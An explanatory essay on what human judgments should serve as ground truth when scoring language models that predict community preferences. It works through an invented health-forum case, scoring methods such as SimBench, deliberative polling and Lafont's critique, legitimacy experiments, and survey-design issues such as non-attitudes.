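# Quick, reflected and deliberated judgments as ground truth for models of community preferences

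## What a model of community preferences predicts and how it is checked

A model of community preferences predicts how the members of a group would judge a case they have not been asked about. The group might be the residents of a country, the patients of a clinic or the users of a website. In recent work the model is usually a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers give it a written description of some people and ask how those people would answer. Such models are attractive mainly because surveys take time and money, and some organisations face far more questions than they could ever ask. For example, a company that runs an AI assistant has to decide what the assistant may do in thousands of situations, and its users will not answer a questionnaire about each one.

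Such a prediction is useful only if it matches what people actually judge, so researchers collect human judgments and score the model against them. These judgments are the target. Much of the literature calls them "ground truth", a term that obscures the fact that someone had to decide how to ask for them.

### An invented case: the health forum

Suppose a forum for people with long-term illnesses wants to add an AI assistant. (The forum is fictional, and so are all its numbers.) Its moderators are considering four behaviours:

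- **Dose answers.** When a member asks about a medicine, the assistant states the usual dose range instead of only pointing to a pharmacist.
- **Public corrections.** When a post contains a false medical claim, the assistant corrects it in the thread, where everyone can read the reply.
- **Crisis alerts.** When a member's posts suggest a risk of self-harm, the assistant tells a human moderator.
- **Post history.** The assistant reads a member's old posts and uses them to tailor its answers.

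The moderators want to know what share of members would find each behaviour acceptable. Every member fills in a short survey on joining, with questions about age, illness, privacy and trust in doctors. The moderators give the survey answers to a language model, which predicts 60% acceptance for dose answers, 70% for public corrections, 85% for crisis alerts and 35% for post history (all figures invented).

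### What goes in and what comes out

Real inputs look much like the forum's. *Distribution Shift Alignment* is one method for training models on this task, and *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) gives a typical prompt. It describes a 64-year-old woman interviewed in Germany who rates her interest in politics at 10 out of 10 and her trust in political parties at 0, and who places herself at 6 on a left–right scale. The model must predict how satisfied such people are with the German government, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers treat the probability the model assigns to each of the eleven answers as the predicted share of her subgroup that would give that answer.

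Other inputs are closer to principles. For PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that an AI language model have each of eight qualities, such as being factual and informative. They then talked with several models and rated the responses. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) uses this sequence to test whether information about a participant helps predict that participant's ratings. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the developers of a Swiss language model asked about principles more directly, by having respondents say to what extent AI chatbots should follow each of the eleven articles of a Swiss AI Charter.

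Principles may be an unreliable input. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that most people agree when asked whether an AI should "respect autonomy", and that some of this agreement may come from people who have never seriously considered the question. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. A forum member can endorse privacy in the joining survey and still like an assistant that remembers her old posts. The paper suggests making people face trade-offs to test whether their abstract endorsements predict their concrete judgments at all.

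A model can predict each member's answer (would this member accept dose answers?) or the share of the community that gives each answer. Success at one guarantees little about the other. Suppose 60 of 100 members accept some behaviour. A model that predicts "acceptable" for all 100 is right about 60 people but overestimates the share by 40 points. If it instead predicts "acceptable" for 60 poorly chosen members, it gets the share exactly right but may be right about as few as 20 people.

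Researchers therefore score predictions about individuals separately from predictions about groups. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compares generated answers with each respondent's real answer, then averages the same generated answers within a subgroup and compares the result with the subgroup's real spread. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also has separate research questions for individuals and for the spread of answers in a group. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that no single measure of agreement is enough, because what a simulated sample has to get right depends on how it will be used. The forum's moderators need to know what share of members give each answer, but they would need predictions about individuals if they wanted the assistant to behave differently for each member.

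### Generative social choice, a system that needs such predictions

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into a collective decision, for example by voting. It normally starts from a fixed list of options. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) wanted to let a group choose among all the statements anybody might write instead. Their system uses what participants wrote about an issue to produce a slate, a handful of statements that together represent the participants' views in proportion to how many people hold them.

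Participants have not seen a statement that a language model has just written, so the system has to predict their votes. It does this with what Fish and colleagues call a discriminative query, which takes one person's survey answers and a new statement and predicts the rating that person would give. A generative query writes the candidate statements.

With 100 participants and a slate of five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The system writes several candidate statements, predicts everyone's rating of each, and keeps the one whose 20th-highest predicted rating is highest. It assigns that statement to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings for it, then repeats the process with the remaining 80.

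Fish and colleagues prove that this procedure yields a slate that is proportional in the following sense. If at least 20 people would all rate some possible statement at a given level or higher, at least one of them is assigned a statement that he or she also rates at that level or higher. The proof assumes that the queries return perfect answers, which no language model will provide. In a sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) let each predicted rating differ from the true one by up to a fixed amount, and show that the guarantee weakens gradually as that amount grows. They also mention an earlier pilot of the original process on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, a question similar to the forum's question about post history.

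### Held-out judgments

The model's usefulness depends on how accurate its predictions are. A model that has already been given a person's rating can repeat it, so a fair test uses held-out judgments, which are human judgments that the researchers collected but kept from the model.

The current version of Fish and colleagues' paper does this with an August 2024 survey of 100 US residents on abortion policy. Each participant answered open questions and then rated five example statements from 0 ("very poorly" captures my viewpoint) to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers hid one of the five ratings, gave the model everything else, including the other four ratings and the participant's reasons for them, and had it predict the hidden one. Repeating this for every participant and statement gave 500 predictions, which were off by 0.93 points on average.

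A model that has only learned which statements are popular can still have a low average error. Fish and colleagues therefore also tested whether the model put pairs of ratings in the right order. It correctly ordered 86.7% of the pairs with different true ratings, compared with 50% for guessing. When both ratings were of the same statement, so that popularity could not help, it correctly ordered 83.3%.

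A test shows only how well a model predicts the kind of data that researchers held out. Fish and colleagues hid a rating by someone whose other ratings the model could read, so their result of 0.93 doesn't measure how well the model predicts the ratings of people who never filled in the survey. They also recruited a fresh sample of 100 people to rate the finished slate, but this checks the predictions behind the slate only indirectly. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* splits its data from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, into one part for testing new questions, another for new populations, and a third, smaller part for both at once. Held-out questions can still come from the same surveys families as the training questions, as do almost all of the 278 on which Imam (2026) tests a model in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour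 of European Populations*.

When the model is a language model, its training text may include the published survey results it is tested on. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) call this an inherent risk in *SimBench*, a benchmark built from 20 existing datasets of survey and experiment answers. They think that asking for the whole distribution of answers largely reduces the risk. That seems right for datasets that exist only as individual records, but less convincing where someone has already published the percentages.

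*SimBench* also offers a convenient way to turn predicted shares into a score. Its basic measure is the total variation distance: add up the differences between the human share and the predicted share for every answer, and halve the sum. With only two answers, "acceptable" and "not acceptable", this is just the gap between the two acceptance rates. The score then compares the model's distance with that of a know-nothing prediction that spreads people evenly over the answers:

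score = 100 × (1 − distance of the model from the humans ÷ distance of the even split from the humans)

A perfect prediction scores 100, the even split scores 0, and anything worse than the even split scores below 0. Suppose the forum's moderators ask 200 members to rate the four behaviours and don't give the model their ratings.

| Behaviour (all figures invented) | Model predicts | Held-out members accept | Model's distance | Even split's distance |
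|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose answers | 60% | 52% | 8 | 2 |
| Public corrections | 70% | 78% | 8 | 28 |
| Crisis alerts | 85% | 90% | 5 | 40 |
| Post history | 35% | 30% | 5 | 20 |

For dose answers alone, the formula gives −300 because the members split almost evenly, so the know-nothing prediction of an even split happens to be close. Hu and colleagues avoid such extreme scores by dividing by the even split's average distance over a whole dataset. Here that average is 22.5 points and the model's average distance is 6.5, so the model scores about 71 (again, from invented figures).

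### Three kinds of target

The 200 forum members in the table gave their first answer and moved on. The moderators could have asked them in other ways.

A **quick rating** is a person's first answer, given alone, without added information or discussion. The participant reads a short description and picks a point on a scale, which takes seconds. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses quick ratings. In this study, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 everyday scenarios, such as reading in church or laughing at a job interview, from "extremely inappropriate" (0) to "extremely appropriate" (9). A researcher can compute an average, a share or a spread from the ratings of each scenario, and the models in this study predicted the average.

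A **reflected judgment** is a person's answer after time, information or prompted reasoning, but without discussion. The participant might read a page of arguments, write down reasons, or sleep on the question and answer the next day. This can take from minutes to days. Fish and colleagues do not use the term, but their survey is closer to reflected judgment than to quick rating. Before rating anything, participants wrote about how often they think about abortion, what their opinions rest on and where they feel uncertain, and then summed up their position in three sentences. The median participant spent 26 minutes on the writing. A study like this yields a rating and the reasons for it. If the researchers also recorded a first answer, it also yields the shift between the two answers.

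A **deliberated judgment** is an answer that people give after organised group discussion. Two formats matter most, and they produce quite different data.

In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed in 1988, organisers survey a random sample of the population before and after it meets to discuss an issue. According to Stanford University's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, participants usually receive balanced briefing materials after the first survey. They then spend a weekend in small groups with trained moderators, where they work out questions to put to competing experts and politicians. Finally, they answer the original survey questions again, in private. Some polls add a further measurement. For a Europe-wide poll, Fishkin and Luskin planned three questionnaires, one of them on arrival. Deliberative polls produce individual answers from before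 and after the discussion, in the same format as an ordinary survey.

A citizens' assembly is a group chosen by lot that learns about an issue, discusses it and issues joint recommendations. Members hear from experts and affected groups, can ask for more information, weigh the options with trained facilitators and finally vote. The assembly's report gives its recommendations and vote counts, often with a minority report attached. Members may never answer a fixed question on a scale. A citizens' jury goes through the same phases with fewer people and in less time.

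Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*, a chapter of an OECD study with data up to 2020, gives average sizes and durations. Deliberative polls had 226 participants and lasted 1.6 days. Citizens' assemblies had 90 members who met for 18.8 days over 47 weeks, and juries had 34 members who met for about four days. These averages cover processes that public authorities commissioned, only six of which were full assemblies, so they give only an order of magnitude.

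### The problem

The three targets can give different answers to the same question. In an invented example, 30% of the forum's members accept the use of their post history at first sight, 42% after a day's thought and 60% after a weekend of discussion. The model's prediction of 35% is then off by 5, 7 or 25 points. A rival model that predicts 55% does much worse on quick ratings but much better after discussion, which is a ranking reversal. An assembly of members might produce a recommendation instead of a percentage, such as that the assistant may read old posts if the member has switched the feature on. The targets also represent different things. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe ordinary polls as collecting instinctive opinions, while Stanford University presents the result of a deliberative poll as what the public would conclude if it had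 the chance to become informed. Each target also has its own random variation, which limits how well any model could score. This limit is called the noise ceiling. A moderator who hears that a model is "within five points of the community" therefore learns very little without knowing which judgments the model was compared with.

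## Deciding what the prediction claims to represent

Before choosing a target, the moderators have to decide what the model's percentage should represent. For example, the post history proposal would let the assistant read members' old posts. "Members accept this" could mean that they would say yes if asked this afternoon, or that they would individually say yes after thinking about it for a few days. It could also mean that a cross-section of members would accept the feature after hearing both sides, or that members would go along with a rule allowing it even if they dislike it.

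| What the prediction claims | Judgments to test it against | Use on the forum |
|---|---|---|
| What members say now | Quick ratings from a random sample of members | Forecasting complaints after a launch |
| What each member would say on reflection | Reflected judgments, compared person by person | Advising one member about her own settings |
| What a representative sample would say after informed discussion | Private answers at the end of a deliberative poll | Setting policy: which option keeps its support once people know the arguments |
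| What rule members would accept as legitimate | Members' answers about a stated rule and who made it | Setting policy: whether members who dislike the rule will live with it |

The last row needs its own target. A citizens' assembly can write a rule, but somebody has to ask everyone else whether they accept it. Each of the other three matches has serious critics, even though all three look obvious.

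### What members say now

Quick ratings seem the natural way to test a forecast of complaints, because complaints are also quick reactions. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu doubted that surveys of this kind find an opinion at all. In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973), he attacks three assumptions he thinks every poll makes: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree on which questions deserve asking.

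Against the first assumption, Bourdieu argues that polls produce non-attitudes by making people answer questions they have never thought about. Some people also answer a different question from the one they were asked. In his example, a poll on the French government finds 20% favourable and 50% unfavourable, while 30% don't reply. A newspaper that leaves out the 30% can report that 71% are against the government. Bourdieu objects to treating this as a technicality, because the people who don't reply differ from those who do. Women left more questions unanswered than men, and the gap grew as the questions became more political.

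Bourdieu's team went through the files of French polling institutes and found more than 200 questions about education asked since the protests of May 1968, compared with fewer than twenty between 1960 and 1963. He concludes that the institutes ask about a subject once it has become a problem for politicians. Similarly, the forum's moderators ask about post history because they are thinking of building it. If members could choose the questions, they might ask about a better search function.

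*And Yet It Does Exist!* (Vyalykh, 2021) disputes the charge that public opinion is artificial and partisan, and Bourdieu himself allows that polls can be useful to social science if researchers take precautions. How much Bourdieu's objections matter depends on how the poll answers are used. If a member will give the new feature as little thought as she gave the survey question, an answer she made up on the spot may predict her reaction rather well, but it would be a mistake to call it her settled view.

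Counting all opinions equally causes more trouble for forecasting. Thirty mild objections and thirty furious ones give the same percentage, but the furious members will write most of the complaints. The share of members who find something acceptable is therefore only a rough guide to how many will complain. The moderators should at least record how strongly people object, and a small trial of the feature would let them count actual complaints.

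Bourdieu's point about who sets the questions applies to deliberation as well as to quick ratings. Revel and Pénigaud note that participants in a deliberative poll also choose among options that someone fixed in advance. Members may form a real opinion about post history over a weekend of discussion, even if they would not have raised the question themselves.

### What a member would say on reflection

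The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known account of why some judgments deserve more weight than others. He called the weightier ones considered judgments and defined them by the conditions under which people make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes his definition of them as the judgments "in which our moral capacities are most likely to be displayed without distortion".

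*Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) sets out the conditions. The person must want to reach a correct judgment, be calm and clear-headed, and not stand to gain or lose from her judgment. She must also be reasonably confident in it or able to hold it for some time. Rawls compared her position to that of judges and referees, whose roles are meant to encourage impartiality.

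Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment don't include time spent thinking. A member who is calm, disinterested and sure of her view can meet them in five seconds, and someone who has brooded over an insult for a week may not. Researchers who collect reflected judgments therefore can't assume that a delay or a page of arguments has produced considered judgments in Rawls's sense. They would have to check the conditions directly, for example by asking people how confident they are.

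The conditions for a considered judgment are also a weak filter, according to Rechnitzer and Schmidt, because they exclude obvious sources of error but give no positive reason to think that a judgment is right. The philosophers Kelly and McGrath, whom they discuss, give the deliberately absurd example of someone who calmly, confidently and disinterestedly judges that morality requires people to kill at random now and then.

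The condition about gain and loss is awkward for a community. Read strictly, it could exclude what members with a history of self-harm think about crisis alerts, because they have the most at stake. Yet the moderators most need to hear from these members. Rechnitzer and Schmidt oppose filtering partly for a similar reason, which is that partial or hesitant judgments may still contain something valuable.

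Rechnitzer and Schmidt would include every judgment and sort them through reflective equilibrium, Rawls's method of moving back and forth between general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Either the principles or the judgments can be revised. The member who endorsed privacy in the joining survey but still likes an assistant that remembers her old posts might decide that privacy matters less to her than she had said, or that she had liked the feature without thinking about who could read the data. Rechnitzer and Schmidt acknowledge that several such adjustments can be plausible. If so, there may be no single answer to what she would say on reflection, and the way researchers prompt her to reflect could affect which answer she gives.

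When the assistant advises a member on whether to switch post history on, its prediction should claim to represent her own reflected judgment. The setting affects mainly her, so she has little reason to care what most of a panel concluded. Her first answer is a poor guide if she would later regret it. She can also reject the advice, which limits the damage from a wrong prediction. Researchers have to test such advice by comparing each prediction with that person's reflected judgment.

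Rawls offers less help with claims about the whole community, because his method concerns what a person is justified in believing. His account of considered judgments gives no reason to treat the average of 200 members' reflected judgments as the community's view.

### What a representative sample would say after discussion

Fishkin, the inventor of the deliberative poll, uses a sample's answers to make claims about the whole community. A good random sample starts with the same spread of views as the population, so its first answers show what the public thinks now. If the sample then deliberates under good conditions, he argues, its later answers show what the public would think if everyone had done the same.

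The inference is sound if both the sample and the conditions are good. People can disagree about whether the conditions are good, because someone has to choose the briefing materials and the experts. On the forum, a briefing written by a data-protection lawyer might move members in a different direction from one written by the assistant's developers.

Revel and Pénigaud stress that even when everything goes well, the result is hypothetical, because it describes a more informed public than the one that exists. In their view, there is also no collective will independent of some procedure for eliciting it. Polls, deliberative polls and AI-written summaries all produce representations of it, which can be reasonable but are fallible. They propose two criteria for these representations. The mirror criterion is that people can recognise themselves in the result, and the reflective criterion is that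 they have weighed their own aims against other people's values. Revel and Pénigaud would use the outputs to guide public debate and warn against making them binding.

A model that predicts the result of a deliberative poll represents the community less directly than the poll does. It estimates what a sample would say, and the sample's answers are themselves used to estimate what everyone would say.

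#### Lafont's objection

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont, a critic of Fishkin, accepts his claim that a deliberative poll can show what most citizens would think if they were informed. But she denies that this gives the participants authority to decide for everyone else.

A randomly chosen panel is attractive both as a mirror, because it resembles the population, and as a filter, because discussion improves its members' opinions. Lafont argues that the filter undermines the mirror. If discussion changes participants' minds, they no longer think what the population thinks. The people outside the panel never held the new views, so in her opinion presenting those views as the voice of the people would be "usurpation".

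In the invented case, 60% of participants accept post history after a weekend of discussion and 40% still reject it, although both groups heard the same experts and spent the same amount of time in the discussions. A member who stayed at home therefore can't assume that she would have joined the majority.

Defenders of panels could give up the claim that a panel mirrors the public and rely on the quality of its conclusions. Lafont replies that they would then have no particular reason to insist on a random sample of citizens. Adding foreign experts might improve the conclusions, as might removing people who are likely to be biased, which courts do when they select juries. And if uninformed opinion does not deserve to be considered, it is hard to explain why ordinary citizens should vote in elections.

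#### Replies

Fishkin answers that a government has to act on some majority, so it must choose between an uninformed one and an informed one. His example is a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan on replacing the state pension system with individual investment funds. Support fell from 69% before the discussion to 29% after it. He attributes the fall to participants realising they would have to bear the investment risk themselves. People who did not take part can examine that reason, so he thinks they can follow the panel without following it blindly. He also asks which verdict should count if a jury voted once before a trial and again after it.

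The jury comparison works well as an argument for better-informed judgments, since few people would want a verdict based on the jurors' first vote, before they had deliberated. It is less convincing as an argument that participants have the authority to decide for the community. Jurors have a legal mandate and decide about someone else, whereas participants in the forum's poll would be deciding what happens to posts by other members of their own forum.

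In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) explains that people defer blindly if they have no reason to expect the decisions they defer to will match their own interests, values and aims. Robert Goodin raises the case of someone who defers to majorities because it has been proved mathematically that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way more often than any other rule. Lafont concedes that this person is not deferring blindly.

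The concession seems important because Lafont also holds that an outsider has no more reason to expect to agree with a panel's majority than with its minority. That can't be right for an outsider who knows nothing about her own leanings. If 90% of a good random panel ended up in favour, she probably would have too if she had taken part. Lafont's position is much stronger when the split is 60 to 40 and the outsider already knows that she cares about privacy more than most people do.

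MacKenzie and Warren suggest that citizens without an opinion on an issue could trust a panel's recommendation when they vote in a referendum. Lafont worries that this would make a proposal's opponents seem far more isolated than they are, because a proposal with 65% support might receive 80% of the vote if those citizens followed the panel. Bächtiger and Goldberg more modestly suggest that people look into the arguments when a panel contradicts their own view. Lafont agrees, but points out that such people are making up their own minds.

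Fishkin's long-term answer is to have nearly everyone deliberate. With Bruce Ackerman he proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which citizens would be paid to discuss the issues locally. If it worked, few people would be left out of the deliberation. Lafont prefers to use panels to restart public debate. A minority that wins over a representative panel can show the majority that people like them changed their minds after hearing the arguments. Whether panels should have binding power is still disputed. Lee (2024), in *Empowered Mini-Publics*, counts Lafont's argument among the more persuasive criticisms of giving them that power.

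A model can still predict what a sample would say after informed discussion, and researchers can test the prediction against a real deliberative poll. Lafont's objection applies when someone reports the result as what members think, or adopts it as a rule on that ground alone.

### Considered opinion, current opinion and policy

Another invented example shows how far apart the considered and current views can be. Suppose 3,000 of the forum's 10,000 members accept post history. The moderators invite a representative group of 200 to a weekend of discussion, and acceptance in the group rises from 60 people (30%) to 120 (60%). The other 9,800 members have heard nothing new, so acceptance across the whole forum rises only from 30% to 30.6%.

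The moderators could truthfully announce that 60% of a representative group accepted the feature after discussing it. But it would be false to say that 60% of all members accept it, and if the moderators launched the feature on that basis, about seven in ten members would object. Better reasoning has made the group of 200 less typical of the forum on the question the moderators asked.

They might try to close the gap by publishing the arguments that changed people's minds. That could work, but they won't have evidence that it has until they ask again.

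Current popularity doesn't settle what the policy should be. In the forum's survey, 90% accepted crisis alerts. Suppose most of the remaining 10% have been in a crisis themselves and would stop posting about it if the assistant might report them. The alerts would then fail the people they are for, even if acceptance rose to 95%. A model could predict the 90% perfectly without showing who objects and why, which would matter most to the decision.

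Lafont discusses an example from Philip Pettit in which a country's mild criminal sentences work well, but an offender who avoided prison commits a horrific crime. Politicians then win support by demanding harsher sentences, even though these would do no good. Pettit and Lafont both accept that a majority can want a bad policy, but they disagree about the remedy. Pettit would give oversight of sentencing to a commission that includes ordinary citizens as well as experts. Lafont thinks the lasting protection is to persuade the public as a whole, and she points to European countries where rejection of the death penalty is so settled that manipulation is unlikely to bring it back.

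Lafont also argues that a majority owes reasons to the people who must live under its decisions, even if it thinks those people are wrong. This duty may be weaker in a forum, because members can leave, whereas a state can force its citizens to obey. The duty remains, though, since someone with a rare illness may have nowhere else to go. When moderators set policy, predictions of current and considered opinion are both useful evidence, but the moderators still have to justify their choice.

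### What rule members would accept as legitimate

Legitimacy has two meanings that are easily confused. In the normative sense, a rule or institution is legitimate if it has a justified claim to authority. In the descriptive sense, it is legitimate if people accept its authority. Researchers can measure acceptance and a model can predict it, but as Lafont says of a survey on citizens' panels, people's perceptions of legitimacy can't settle whether a claim to authority is justified.

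Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, measured acceptance for a problem close to the forum's. They studied whether Facebook users care who decides which posts to remove, comparing paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels, and digital juries, which are temporary groups of ordinary users who deliberate on a case. Based on research about courts, they expected users to regard juries as more legitimate than expert panels.

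They began with 58 real Facebook posts and asked 56 people whether each should come down. From these they selected nine posts that divided opinion, three each on incitement to violence, hate speech and misinformation. (One post got in by mistake, and leaving it out made no meaningful difference to the size of the effects.)

In the main experiment, 93 US Facebook users each saw four decisions, one from each process. Posts were randomly paired with processes, and whether the decision was to remove the post or leave it up was also random. Participants learned only afterwards that the decisions weren't real. For each decision, they answered five questions on a five-point scale: whether they were satisfied with how the process had handled it, whether the process could be trusted, whether it could be fair and impartial, whether Facebook should keep using it, and whether it should have the authority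 to decide. Their answers were added up to give a legitimacy score with a range of 20 points.

Expert panels scored 1.81 points higher than algorithms and 1.68 points higher than digital juries. The other differences, including experts' 1.02-point lead over contractors, were too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. When participants compared the processes directly, 41% called expert panels the most trustworthy and 28% chose juries. Many worried that jurors would impose their own views or would not be vetted. One complained that the randomly chosen jurors "could be just about anybody".

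Agreement with the decision had a much larger effect. Each step on a five-point scale of agreement added about 1.87 points to the score, so a participant who fully agreed gave a rating about 7.4 points higher than one who fully disagreed, roughly four times the gap between experts and algorithms. Agreement alone explained 27% of the variation in the scores. The outcomes were random, so the effect can't be due to some processes making better decisions than others. Pan and colleagues also did not find that scores clearly held up better under any particular process when participants disagreed with the outcome.

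The study probably shows the effect of agreement at its strongest, because the posts were deliberately divisive and one of the five questions asked about satisfaction with the particular decision. The researchers did, however, find consistent results when they analysed each question separately. Participants read only a short description of each process. They neither saw a jury deliberate nor read its reasons, so the low scores are weak evidence of how users would receive a real panel that had explained itself. The make-up of a panel may matter too. Pow, van Dijk and Marien, whose survey Lafont discusses, found that people were more willing to accept a citizens' assembly's decision when they saw its members as like themselves, even after allowing for whether they favoured the outcome.

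The experiment gives the forum's moderators reason not to assume that members will accept a rule because a panel of members wrote it. The moderators could run their own version by telling members that the assistant will read old posts unless a member switches this off, and randomly varying whether the rule came from the moderators, a group of doctors or a panel of members. They would then ask members whether they accept the rule, and withhold the answers from the model. They would need to score the model separately on members who dislike the feature. If 30% of members like it and nearly all of them accept the rule, the model can predict their acceptance from their liking, so only its predictions for the other 70% can show whether it has learned anything about legitimacy.

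## Collecting quick individual ratings

The forum's moderators can collect quick ratings in an afternoon with a short survey. But seemingly minor choices, such as whether to offer a "no opinion" option, can change what the survey measures.

### Designing the survey

The moderators should invite members chosen at random from the membership list. If they posted an open link instead, they would mostly hear from members who post a lot or have strong feelings about AI. Random selection also lets them estimate how far the result might be off by chance. With a random sample of 200 members, an acceptance rate near 50% will be within about 7 points of the true rate in 95 out of 100 samples, and with 1,000 members it will be within about 3 points. These margins assume that everyone replies, so the moderators should check how the members who replied differ from those who didn't.

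Each item should describe one behaviour in enough detail for two members to picture the same thing. "The assistant uses members' data" won't do. "The assistant reads your old posts to tailor its answers to you, unless you switch this off" is better. A couple of extra words can turn an item into a different question. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, don't count "Is this response accurate?" and "Is this response accurate and complete?" as two wordings of one question, because completeness is a new criterion. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers.)

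A yes/no item gives the acceptance rate directly but doesn't show how strongly people feel. A five-point scale from "completely unacceptable" to "completely acceptable" records some of that, but the moderators need to decide in advance which points count as acceptance. Few people have opinions about post history precise enough for a 100-point scale. Ratings can also conflict with choices. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research from 1971 in which people chose one option over another but gave the rejected option the higher rating. If the moderators have to decide between two versions of a feature, they should therefore show members both and let them choose.

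"No opinion" needs its own box, separate from the middle of the scale. A member who picks the middle may have weighed the arguments and be torn, while a member without an opinion hasn't weighed them. Adding a "don't know" option can greatly change the distribution of answers, according to survey research that Ghafouri and colleagues review. The moderators should report how many members ticked "no opinion", for the reason Bourdieu gave. They also have to specify whether the model should predict acceptance among all members or only among those with an opinion.

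The items should appear in a different random order for each member, because someone who has just read about crisis alerts may see post history as one more form of surveillance.

Finally, the moderators should show each member some items again, preferably in a later session. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. They estimate that judging one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeated items. Even at 8%, 15 repeats would require rating nearly 190 items, which is too many to expect of an unpaid forum member. With a few repeats per member, the moderators can still estimate how stable the answers to a question are across the forum, but they can't tell which members are reliable.

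### Own approval and perceived approval

An item also has to make clear whose approval it is about. Suppose 60 of 100 members approve of public corrections. If moderators ask "Do you approve?", 60 say yes. If they ask "Would most members approve?", all 100 should say yes if they know the forum well, because most do. A model that predicted one of these results perfectly would be 40 percentage points off on the other.

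Members may also misjudge each other. Psychologists speak of pluralistic ignorance when people privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most others reject it. Many members might be happy for the assistant to state a dose range and still assume that everyone else would find it reckless. Their beliefs about others could help predict whether they will defend the feature in public, but are a poor measure of how many members want it. If the moderators need to know both what members want and what they believe about others, they can ask "Do you approve?" and then "Out of 100 members, how many do you think would approve?", and compare the answers to the second question with the actual approval rate.

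Small changes in the question have a similar effect in Rai, Kuang and colleagues' *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), in which 871 people read short descriptions of everyday misbehaviour and picked what an observer would do about it and what an observer should do. People expected gossip but did not endorse it. The same people can therefore treat "would" and "should" as different questions, even though a hurried survey writer might use either word. The study doesn't compare people's own approval with the approval they expect from others.

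### What quick ratings are good at

Quick ratings take little time and effort, so researchers can collect many of them. If each participant in the study by Strimling and colleagues had given 50 ratings, the study would have collected 27,750. The ratings are also independent, because each person answers alone. One persuasive member can't sway the rest, and every additional member adds new information. Ten people from the same discussion group have heard the same arguments, so researchers learn less from their answers than from those of ten strangers. Quick ratings also capture members' first reactions, which researchers need to forecast complaints.

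Strimling and colleagues show how well models can predict this kind of target. Their scenarios combined 37 behaviours, such as crying or taking a selfie, with 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview. They report about 40 ratings per scenario, although 27,750 ratings across 555 scenarios would give 50. They asked each model five times to estimate the average rating people in the United States would give, and averaged its five answers.

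GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, missed the human average by 0.68 points on the ten-point scale, less than any of the 555 participants did. Three models that the researchers tested in August 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) missed by 0.76 to 0.87 points and came closer than at least 98% of participants. Rounding the models' predictions to whole numbers, as on the scale people used, made little difference, and GPT-4.5 still came closer than 553 participants.

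The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants were giving their own ratings, not trying to predict the average. If half the forum's members rate a feature 1 and half rate it 9, the average is 5, a rating that nobody gave. A model that answers 5 is then exactly right, and every member is off by 4 points.

Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly estimating a shared norm, not stating their personal taste. That is plausible for shouting in church but seems less so for post history, where members know how they feel about their own posts and may not yet share a norm. The researchers themselves suggest a fairer comparison, in which people and models both predict the average rating.

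The best model depends on the measure. GPT-5 tracked the differences between scenarios best, explaining 91% of the variation in the human averages compared with 89% for GPT-4.5, but its predictions were further from the averages than GPT-4.5's. The moderators would be better served by GPT-5 for ranking features by popularity and by GPT-4.5 for forecasting a percentage.

The models also made similar mistakes. Participants rated reading in church 6.43 on average, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73. The researchers suspect that participants thought of hymn books and scripture, and that the models treated the scenario as reading a novel. Across all scenarios, the errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.29 and 0.60, so averaging several models' predictions would remove only part of the error.

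### Non-attitudes and constructed preferences

A model can predict quick ratings accurately even when they reflect little real opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse published a study of people who had answered the same political questions more than once. As Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it, the answers on several issues correlated so weakly over time that many respondents seemed to have no stable attitude. The term "non-attitudes" originally described such responses. People without an opinion may answer anyway because they want to be cooperative or don't want to look ignorant. Well-informed people do this too when a question is new to them.

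In 1995 the psychologist Paul Slovic described how people often have no ready-made preference, so they construct one from whatever considerations come to mind when asked. A forum member who has just read about a data leak may reject the post-history feature, then accept it a week later after explaining her medication to the assistant for the third time. Both answers reflect things she cares about. If she would accept the feature on three occasions out of four, she has a weak preference for it, whereas repeated questions to someone with a non-attitude would reveal no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that a weak preference can be worth recording.

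Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in real data by searching PRISM for cases in which one person had rated the same response from the same model to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44. One participant rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a non-committal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

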